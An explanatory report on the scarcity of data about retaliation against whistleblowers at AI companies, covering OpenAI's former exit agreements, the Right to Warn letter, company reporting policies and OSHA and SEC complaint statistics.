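# Retaliation against whistleblowers at AI companies: why data is scarce and what the evidence shows

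## What counts as retaliation, and what it would take to measure it

No reliable figure exists for how often AI companies punish employees who raise concerns about their work. Individual cases become public, usually through a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a post by someone who has left, and some are well documented. But nobody outside the companies knows how many people have spoken up, so nobody can say whether these cases are typical. Data is scarce in other industries too. Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to advise policymakers on an office that would receive tips about AI companies. They knew of only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing in any field, so they had to assemble their own set of 30 cases from 1978 to 2020. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, were already asking whether most whistleblowers really suffer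 for what they do or whether that belief is a myth.

### Whistleblowers and retaliation

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside the organisation or outside it. An engineer who tells her manager that the team skipped a safety test is a whistleblower, and so is a researcher who goes to a newspaper after resigning. Legal definitions are often narrower. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law in a list of areas such as product safety and data protection. It covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, but it doesn't protect people who report a danger that no EU rule addresses.

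Retaliation is harm done to a worker because they raised a concern. The directive's definition lists fifteen forms and covers omissions as well as acts, so withholding a promotion can qualify. Dismissal is the most visible form. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

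A demoted employee keeps a job but has less work or lower standing. The clearest examples come from outside AI. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review of research on poorer countries, describes employers who demoted health workers for reporting misconduct and sent some for psychiatric assessment. Exclusion is less visible than demotion. A researcher stops being invited to the meetings where colleagues plan the next project, and no document records the change. In *Know Your Rights*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes, uses being left out of meetings as its example of a punishment that is hard to recognise. A bad reference may be harder to detect than demotion or exclusion, because the applicant often never hears what the old employer told the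 new one.

Finally, a legal threat can silence someone without a lawsuit. A letter warning a former employee that she has broken her confidentiality agreement (a contract term that forbids her to share a company's non-public information) may be enough, even if a court would refuse to enforce the agreement. In 2025, after a campaign group asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to the technology news outlet The Information, which did not name the company. Because the letter went to an organisation rather than a worker, it is an example of an AI company using a legal threat, but not a clear case of retaliation against a whistleblower.

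### The retaliation rate

The quantity that would settle how common all this is can be written as a fraction:

**retaliation rate = people punished for raising a concern ÷ people who raised a concern**

Calculating a retaliation rate requires a denominator, the number of people who reported misconduct. In an older American survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies, about 8% (roughly 39 people) said they had experienced retaliation, according to a summary titled *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*.

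Beri and Baker's 30 cases give a very different rate of 57 to 67%, or 17 to 20 cases, depending on how many of the unclear ones count as retaliation. Both figures may be right for the people they describe. Internal auditors are employed to find and report problems, so their reports may not surprise anyone. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that this tilts the sample towards famous ones. Whistleblowers often become famous partly because of how their employer responded.

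This is selection bias, which occurs when the visible cases differ systematically from the hidden ones. Suppose 100 employees at a company raise concerns and the company punishes 10 of them. Five of those 10 go public, as does one of the other 90. An outsider sees six whistleblowers, five of them punished, and concludes that the retaliation rate is 83%, when it is actually 10%. The outsider therefore overestimates the risk of speaking up, but also undercounts the people harmed, because half of the punishments stay hidden.

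### Why both halves are hard to count

The top number is hard to measure because it depends on motive. OSHA lists four things that a US retaliation complaint must establish: the worker did something the law protects (protected activity), the people behind the decision knew or suspected it (employer knowledge), the worker suffered harm (adverse action), and the protected activity led to the harm (the "nexus"). Emails and personnel files can often establish the first three. The nexus is harder to prove because an employer that wants to punish someone has reason to give a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. The OpenAI dismissal illustrates the problem. Its timing is suggestive, but an employee who has raised a concern can also commit misconduct, so an outsider cannot tell from timing alone which explanation is true.

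The answer may also depend on where the dispute takes place. Under the EU directive, if a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves it had proper grounds. A legal system that leaves the burden of proof with the worker will confirm fewer cases on the same facts, so a count of legally proven retaliation partly reflects the rules of proof. A count based on workers' own accounts, by contrast, will include some dismissals that would have happened anyway.

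The bottom number is hard to count because most concerns begin in private and many end there. *Call on AI companies*, an open appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Three-quarters of the people who received awards for their tips had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations. That figure covers only people who eventually went outside. When a manager listens and fixes the problem, nobody has a reason to tell a regulator or a journalist, so the concerns that are handled best are the least likely to be publicly recorded.

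Even with full access to a company, someone would have to decide what counts as raising a concern. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly over the risks of the technology. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes how staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and how some urged top executives to pause development. The employees who went to executives clearly raised a concern, but it is less clear whether a worker who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat did. Counting such messages would greatly increase the number of concerns and so lower the measured rate of retaliation, even if the company treated people no differently.

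### Counts, rates and fear

Public discussion often conflates the number of known cases, the retaliation rate and the fear of retaliation. The number of known cases is the easiest to obtain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, noted that no new whistleblower or retaliation incident at OpenAI had become public since the previous edition that summer, and described a new whistleblower case at Google. The absence of new public cases at a company is equally consistent with the company treating its critics well and with its critics keeping quiet.

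Counts of whistleblower cases also mix different outcomes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous. These are cases of people speaking up, and what happened to them afterwards varies, so the total can't be used to calculate a retaliation rate. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, faced surveillance and sanctions, won two legal cases and still has no job. Another of the six named whistleblowers still works for the company they criticised.

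The review of health care research also cites a survey of anti-fraud professionals in which whistleblowers had met with suppression in 46% of the countries represented. That figure is a share of countries, not of whistleblowers, so a country with one such case counts as much as a country with a thousand.

Researchers call fear of retaliation the perceived threat of retaliation, which *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* defines as the whistleblower's own estimate of the danger in disclosing wrongdoing. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Among the reasons they gave, 42% cited fear of blacklisting in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares. A marketing agency ran the survey,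 so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure how many people companies punish, because those who kept quiet in a meeting had not, on that occasion, raised a concern.

But fear does affect the other two quantities. If employees who expect punishment stay silent, those who speak up may be the ones with the most secure jobs or the mildest complaints, and few of them will face retaliation. A company that frightened its staff enough could have a retaliation rate near zero, so a falling rate is good news only if people are still raising concerns.

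### What is particular to AI companies

Few companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. AIWI lists six for an anonymous survey of their staff: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A specialist in testing frontier models who falls out with one of them has perhaps five others to apply to, run by people who know one another, while an accountant in the same position has thousands. Blacklisting in such a market would not need a formal agreement, and an applicant turned down by two or three companies could hardly prove it had happened.

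The teams most likely to notice a danger are also small. At xAI the safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, according to AIWI. In a group that size, a manager can guess who wrote an anonymous report from its content. Companies also have better tools for identifying sources than they used to. AIWI describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents and work out which employees had access to the information. Small teams also make it hard to publish statistics without revealing identities, since a company that reported one concern and one departure in a team of three would be identifying the person.

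Dismissal can be expensive for employees at these companies because much of their pay comes as shares that become theirs only after a period of service. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put at risk about $2 million in shares he had already earned, 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused to sign the company's exit agreement in 2024. The sums may be larger for current staff, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public when Coxon resigned.

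Trade secrecy limits whom an employee may safely tell. Under a 2016 US law, a person may disclose a trade secret without liability if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report a suspected violation of law. The legal research group LawAI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* accepts that companies have a real interest in secrecy, because a law that protected every disclosure would let a firm obtain a rival's methods by hiring its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the trade-secret argument in lobbying against bills with whistleblower protections.

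Like the 2016 rule, most protections against retaliation depend on a violation of law. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. California, where most of the frontier companies have their headquarters, protects reports of violations of any law or regulation, which is broad but leaves out dangers that are legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example. A company finds in its own tests that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubted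 that she would have any legal recourse, because it was uncertain whether the company had broken a law.

California has since enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects some reports of danger. Its threshold is a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the employee in the example might well remain unprotected. New York and Illinois protect reports of lawful dangers more broadly. Company promises can also go further than the law. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise AI safety issues, whether or not a law is involved. The fired employee is a whistleblower who has suffered retaliation in the ordinary sense, but she may have no legal complaint to file, and a tally of complaints would then leave her out.

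### Where the numbers could come from

Surveys come closest to measuring the rate of retaliation, because researchers can ask a defined group who raised a concern and what happened to them afterwards, as in the study of auditors. Surveys of AI staff have so far focused more on fear and the obstacles to speaking up. Official complaint statistics supply part of the numerator, the number of people who suffered retaliation, but they cover only alleged cases that fit a statute, and not every authority collects them. Under the EU directive, member states are asked for the yearly number of reports and investigations, but not for how many of the people reporting suffered retaliation. Non-profits that help whistleblowers can count the people who come to them, but people already in trouble are likely to be over-represented in that group. Lawsuits add only a handful of cases to the numerator, but they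 allow lawyers to demand documents and question managers about their motives. Dismissals disputed in the press may also belong in the numerator, but the motives for them remain unsettled. Contracts and company policies supply neither part of the rate, but they strongly affect which cases appear in the other sources.

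## Contracts and company policies that keep cases out of sight

For years, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Few outsiders knew about this until May 2024, because those who signed also had to promise not to reveal the terms. The text is now public, and it is the best available example of how a contract can keep a concern, or retaliation for raising one, out of court files, newspapers and researchers' counts.

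### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI (2024) told a resigning employee in a letter that her units (stakes in OpenAI that staff receive as part of their pay) would stop vesting on her last day. To keep the units that had already vested, she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days. But the release, a separate contract, lapsed if she didn't sign it within seven days. It gave her no severance pay, only the right to keep the units she had already earned.

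In return, she gave up every legal claim arising from her time at the company, including whistleblowing and retaliation claims and claims she didn't yet know she had. She also accepted a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise a company, even with public facts. It barred her from making disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date and no exception for true statements.

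The employee had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. If OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to arbitration, where an appointed decision-maker settles them privately, usually without a public record.

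She could still give information to any state or federal agency, obey a court order and use her rights under US labour law. But if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf, she gave up any money it won for her.

Suppose a safety researcher believes that her manager froze her out after she objected to a product launch. She resigns, and a week later she signs OpenAI's release to protect her vested units. She can no longer sue for retaliation, tell a journalist what happened, or explain why she is silent. Unless she goes to a government agency, nobody outside the company will learn of her case. OpenAI required the release from everyone who left with vested units, whether or not they had raised a concern, so the release isn't evidence that any such case occurred, but it would keep one out of the public record.

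### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking the loss of most of his family's wealth. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his reason: "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but couldn't support his criticism with non-public information.

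Six days later the reporter Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the exit agreements in Vox. She has since said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also wrote, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision and that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job.

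Altman's account of what he knew is in dispute. After he gave it, Vox published incorporation documents from April 2023 with his signature, as Business Insider reported. According to AIWI, the documents contained the clawback provisions, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

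On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement language from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from the old terms, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). His name is also on the exit letter, as general counsel. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the company said it had never taken back equity, even from people who didn't sign.

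Kokotajlo believed he had forfeited his shares, while OpenAI maintains that it never took anyone's. Both may be right if the company never carried out the step its letter described. On the public evidence, OpenAI threatened departing staff with a heavy loss, but nobody has shown that it imposed one. This makes retaliation harder to study, because when a threat succeeds, researchers have no punishment to record.

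The number of people it silenced is also unclear. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and it counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The rest are not necessarily still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of prominent former staff who had not said whether they were free to speak, removed several names after those people reported that they had never signed. Another former employee wrote in reply that he had signed "the secret general release" and had since taken legal advice on it. An outsider can't tell whether people are quiet because a contract binds them, because they have nothing critical to say, or because they'd rather not discuss it.

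Anthropic's standard severance agreements included terms similar to OpenAI's. In July 2024, after LessWrong users discussed them, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that it would not enforce them in past agreements and that anyone who had signed could say so.

These changes were voluntary. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any frontier AI company could still offer equally broad terms. Because even terms that a court might not enforce can deter a whistleblower, they favoured a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would stop employees from signing away the rights it creates.

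### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, but accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one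 existed.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry". The pattern of signatures is consistent with that fear, though people can have other reasons to sign anonymously, such as not wanting to embarrass colleagues.

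The named signatories show little sign of having been blacklisted. Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. But they were well-known researchers with sought-after skills, and a Harvard law professor, Lawrence Lessig, represented them for free, so their experience is weak evidence of how a contractor or a junior engineer would be treated. OpenAI responded to the letter by welcoming "rigorous debate" and pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Google didn't reply to requests for comment.

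In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to Transformer, they were concerned that the terms appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, and the exit release gives this claim some support, since signatories kept the right to inform any agency. But employees also promised to forgo "monetary or other recovery", and it is unclear whether that covered the large awards the SEC pays to people whose tips lead to successful cases.

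Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the complaint. The agency rarely announces an inquiry that ends without charges, so the lack of news doesn't show that it found nothing wrong. Five senators wrote to Altman that month about the agreements. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked him, among other things, how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. A published answer would have provided a rare count of people trying to raise concerns at a frontier AI company.

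### Confidentiality, settlement and arbitration

Even after a company ends its non-disparagement clauses, confidentiality agreements limit what a whistleblower can prove. OpenAI's exit release defined confidential information to include not only technical secrets but also staffing, operational procedures, "practices" and contract provisions, and a former employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of them. A person under such a term can tell a reporter that she left over safety, but she can't safely describe the test that her team skipped or show the email in which her manager told her to drop the subject. Without those details, a newspaper may have no story, or only a vague one that the company can deny.

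A settlement comes later, once there is a dispute. The company pays, the worker drops the claim, and both usually promise not to discuss it. If the worker had already sued, the complaint stays in the court file, but no judge decides whether the employer retaliated. If the worker settled before suing, there is no court file. Employers also settle weak claims to save legal fees, so a settlement is poor evidence of guilt. AIWI mentions a dispute over Google's dismissal of an employee, allegedly for speaking up about research misconduct. Google first tried to have the case thrown out, then settled. OpenAI's standard exit release had even people with no dispute agree to a "full and complete settlement" of their claims, and it included a clause in which the company admitted no liability.

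Arbitration moves the whole dispute out of court. Job applicants accept OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting an application. If OpenAI hires them, the agreement covers most later disputes, including those over whistleblowing and retaliation. One arbitrator hears the case. Before the hearing, each side may question three factual witnesses under oath, send ten written questions and request documents. The arbitrator must give written reasons, but the decision is sent to the two sides rather than published, and the public normally sees it only if one of them asks a court to enforce it.

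The agreement also prevents employees from combining their claims. If ten employees think the same executive punished them for the same objection, each must bring a separate case, and a finding in one is not binding in the others. In open court, their lawyers could read one another's filings and notice the pattern.

These limits have exceptions, some of which OpenAI wrote itself. Workers can still file a charge with a government agency, and they can talk publicly about a retaliation claim, even one in arbitration, as long as they don't disclose confidential material. Claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at companies with publicly traded shares, can still go to court, which may matter more if OpenAI goes public. But researchers who search court records won't find the claims that go to arbitration.

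### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Private arbitration can also restrain speech that has already become public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) until 2017, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta went to arbitration, claiming she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving, and obtained an emergency ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

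The order was still in force late that year, when she appeared on stage at the Barbican in London and mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook. By June 2026, her lawyer was saying he couldn't promote the book either.

Meta has called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives. It says that it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, that she entered the separation agreement voluntarily, and that she has not had to make any payments under it. The emergency ruling concerned her contract and did not decide whether what she wrote is true.

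Whether this is retaliation depends on whether enforcing a contract can count as retaliation. She reported what she saw as wrongdoing, and the company responded with a legal measure that could ruin her financially. Meta would answer that it is enforcing a promise, and that it would do the same to a former employee whose criticisms were trivial. Neither description is obviously wrong. The case wouldn't appear in a count of retaliation lawsuits, because Meta brought it, and did so in a private forum. The public knows about it largely because she had written a popular book. Separately, the National Labor Relations Board, the US federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, has ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegally broad.

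### Tracing leaks and demanding messages

An employee who can't speak openly may still pass information to a reporter anonymously. OpenAI's leak-tracing version of ChatGPT makes that riskier. Companies have real secrets to protect, but access records show only who could have opened a document, not why it was leaked. The same search will therefore find an employee who sold a secret and one who was worried about a safety test. An employee who knows about the tool may decide not to contact a reporter, which leaves no leak or dismissal to study.

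Lawsuits give companies another way to learn who has been talking. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena covered his private messages with former OpenAI employees and others.

Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode had supported Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company without fully disclosing its funding, which he said raised legitimate questions about who was behind it. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, and in April 2025 the company countersued him for what it called "bad-faith tactics". Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. The subpoena to Calvin was not retaliation against a whistleblower as this report uses the term, because he never worked for OpenAI. Any effect on whistleblowers would be indirect. A former employee who has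 confided in an advocacy group might reasonably wonder whether the company's lawyers will read the messages.

### What companies publish about their own systems

A company could make up for much of this by reporting on itself. On 30 July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to persuade AI companies to do so. AIWI reported in *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) that five of the six companies it examined had not even published their rules for handling concerns. The exception was OpenAI, which published its policy in October 2024, a few months after the row over exit agreements.

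Transformer criticized OpenAI's policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. AIWI doubted that the promise not to retaliate was legally binding.

Anthropic has since published a policy too. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for testing its models and containing their dangers. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it also has a broader, internal whistleblowing policy on violations of law and company standards. The table compares the six companies in AIWI's campaign, using scores out of ten from the Institute's July 2026 index.

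| Company | Policy public in July 2025? | Policy public by June 2026? | Overall quality of policy | Exempts safety reports from secrecy agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes, for its safety rules | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No | No, summary only | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | No | 0.5 | 0 |

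The institute gave a quality score of zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than a bad policy. High scores can rest on a company's own word. Google DeepMind scored close to Anthropic without having published a whistleblowing policy, because the institute also counted what Google told it in a questionnaire. But in answers that the Future of Life Institute collected in November 2025, Google said that it did have a public policy and pointed to its general code of conduct.

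Asked in a questionnaire whether any of its agreements could deter people from disclosing AI risks, OpenAI replied in 2026 that it still had confidentiality clauses that "could impact some forms of public disclosure", with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. It kept non-disparagement terms only where it and a departing employee had agreed not to disparage each other. Google gave a similar answer about confidentiality in 2025, while Anthropic replied that its agreements contained no such restrictions.

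OpenAI did not tick "former employees" on the list of people its policy protects from retaliation, although former employees have been its most prominent critics. It also claimed to protect disclosures to outsiders such as journalists, but the note it added mentions only government agencies. In 2025 the company gave no deadlines for responding to a report, but by 2026 it had committed to acknowledging one within seven days and giving an update within 30. California's SB 53, which requires monthly updates for some reports of catastrophic risk, may have prompted the change.

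Employees may not use even a good reporting policy. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that many didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on how to report concerns. If that is accurate, employees at that company could draw attention to themselves just by learning how to report a concern.

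None of the companies that AIWI or the Future of Life Institute examined publishes how many concerns it receives, what came of them, or how many people complained of retaliation afterwards. Some may keep these figures privately. But all nine companies in the institute's 2026 index scored zero both for measuring outcomes and for checking on whistleblowers for a year after an investigation ends. A company that never checks what happened to the people who reported concerns could not calculate its own retaliation rate.

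Publishing statistics on whistleblowing cases is common elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so, mostly in their annual reports. Volkswagen is the closest comparison to OpenAI. Both published their whistleblowing policies after a scandal, but Volkswagen also releases yearly statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute.

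The institute names Microsoft as another company that does this, which weakens any argument that a technology firm can't. Microsoft develops frontier models, though it isn't among the nine companies in the index. A total for a company that large wouldn't show how its AI staff in particular fare, but individuals would be much harder to identify from it than from a figure for one small safety team.

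Publishing the number of whistleblower reports wouldn't be enough, because a low number may mean that staff don't trust the system. AIWI suggests that companies also publish the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who left after making a report. The share who left would come closest to a retaliation rate, but some of them would have left anyway, so companies would also need to publish the departure rate of comparable staff.

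## What official complaint statistics record

Workers whose contracts don't silence them can complain to the government, and some agencies publish yearly totals. The largest set of US figures on retaliation comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 of them as cases. Neither number shows how many came from AI companies.

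### How a complaint becomes a number

Suppose a tester at a frontier AI company tells her manager that a new model helps users write malware, and the company fires her. She complains to OSHA. An investigator checks whether any of the 25 federal statutes OSHA enforces protects her report. As LawAI explains, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead written protections one industry or subject at a time, such as those for railway workers and food handlers.

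The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers most private employers, but it protects workers who raise concerns about safety and health at work, and malware mainly threatens people outside the workplace. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act might protect the tester if she worked for a publicly traded company such as Google and could argue that it had misled investors about the model. At a privately held company, she would probably have no federal statute to rely on.

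If no law covers the complaint, OSHA closes it without opening a case. Most complaints end at about this stage, for reasons that include missing information, filing with the wrong agency, and gaps in the law. The tester would be one of more than 10,000 people a year who are counted only in the total of complaints received.

If a statute does apply, OSHA dockets the complaint, meaning it opens a formal case. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, which the law firm Conn Maciel Carey wrote for employers, describes the next steps. The employer submits its account, and the worker can rebut it. The investigator reads the documents, may interview managers and colleagues, and sometimes tries to mediate. In a workplace-safety case, if the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, government lawyers decide whether to sue on the worker's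 behalf.

The state where a whistleblower works also affects where her complaint is counted. California, home to most of the frontier companies, runs its own workplace-safety and whistleblower programme, the largest of the state plans according to OSHA (2025). States with such plans completed 1,279 whistleblower investigations in 2025, which OSHA lists separately from the 3,245 that its own staff completed. The federal total alone leaves out much of the country, since state plans cover over 40% of American workers.

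Many claims never reach either system. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, tells employers that people dismissed after warning about AI risks may bring retaliation claims under California or New York law. They can take those claims to court, where no labour agency will count them.

### What OSHA finds

OSHA sorts closed cases into six outcomes. A "merit" finding means the investigator sided with the worker. "Settled" covers agreements reached through OSHA, and "settled other" covers agreements the two sides reached on their own. OSHA can also dismiss a case, or the worker can withdraw it. A "kick-out" occurs when OSHA hasn't decided within the time the statute allows and the worker takes the case to federal court.

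The most recent outcomes that OSHA has published are for fiscal year 2023:

| Outcome | All statutes | Workplace safety | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Settled | 509 | 412 | 4 |
| Settled other | 359 | 263 | 13 |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 1,550 | 73 |
| Kick-out | 42 | 0 | 12 |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 451 | 10 |
| Total | 3,649 | 2,688 | 114 |

In 2023, OSHA investigators found for the worker in 23 of 3,649 cases, or 0.6%. OSHA also counts settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, which raises the share to 24%. That combined share stayed between 24% and 27% every year from 2018 to 2023, while findings for the worker fell from 44 to 23.

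Neither figure shows that retaliation is rare or that three-quarters of complaints are false. An employer that expects to lose has good reason to settle before the investigator finishes. A dismissal may mean that the employer had a sound reason for what it did, or that the worker filed too late. The deadline is 30 days for workplace-safety cases and 180 days for Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

The Sarbanes-Oxley column is the most relevant to AI companies with public shares. Those cases made up only 3% of the cases OSHA closed but more than a quarter of the kick-outs. The table does not record what happens after a worker goes to court, including whether she wins. The workplace-safety column has no kick-outs because that law does not let workers sue on their own behalf.

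### Why the share upheld is not a retaliation rate

Everyone in OSHA's table has already alleged retaliation, so the table can't supply the denominator.

Suppose that 1,000 people raise a concern at each of two companies. The first company punishes 40 of them and the second punishes 400. At both, half of those punished complain to OSHA, and a quarter of the complaints end in a settlement or a merit finding. The first company therefore has 5 successful complaints and the second has 50. The share of complaints that succeed is 25% at both companies, even though the retaliation rate is 4% at the first and 40% at the second.

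Raw complaint totals also change for reasons unrelated to how employers behave. OSHA projected that complaints would fall by about 3% in 2026, to 13,701, and attributed the drop to a new online form that redirects people who have come to the wrong agency. Someone who didn't know about the form might take the drop as a sign that retaliation had declined.

Delays in handling cases could also lower complaint totals. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, while the number of new cases grew. The agency still cut the average age of a pending case from more than 180 days to 151. It warned in its 2027 budget request that a large backlog could discourage workers from reporting hazards or violations if they expect a retaliation claim to take too long.

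The outcome figures are also old. In May 2026, the newest year on OSHA's public data page was still 2023. The agency has more recent records. The federal data catalogue lists an OSHA (2021) whistleblower dataset that was last modified in December 2025, but access to it is labelled "restricted public". A researcher might learn more by formally requesting those records than by using the published tables.

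OSHA may soon stop counting complaints under 24 of the 25 statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, because its budget request proposed moving them to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Department of Labor. About 30% of complaints concern those statutes. If the move goes ahead, comparing totals from before and after it will require adding the two offices' counts together.

### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

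The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 whistleblower tips for the year. A tip is information about a possible breach of securities law. The sender need not work for the company concerned, so the total includes tips from investors who suspect a fraudulent share offering and from strangers who have noticed odd trading.

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, after sending more than 14,000 in 2024. Without their tips, the 2025 total would have been about 15,000. Because two people can nearly double the count, it is a poor guide to how many insiders speak up, and a worse one to how many face retaliation for it.

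The SEC can act against employers that retaliate, but its report gives no number of retaliation cases. The closest it comes is a remark that some whistleblowers who shared an award of about $12 million "suffered hardships as a result of their reporting". The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, but it doesn't publish how many of them lost their jobs.

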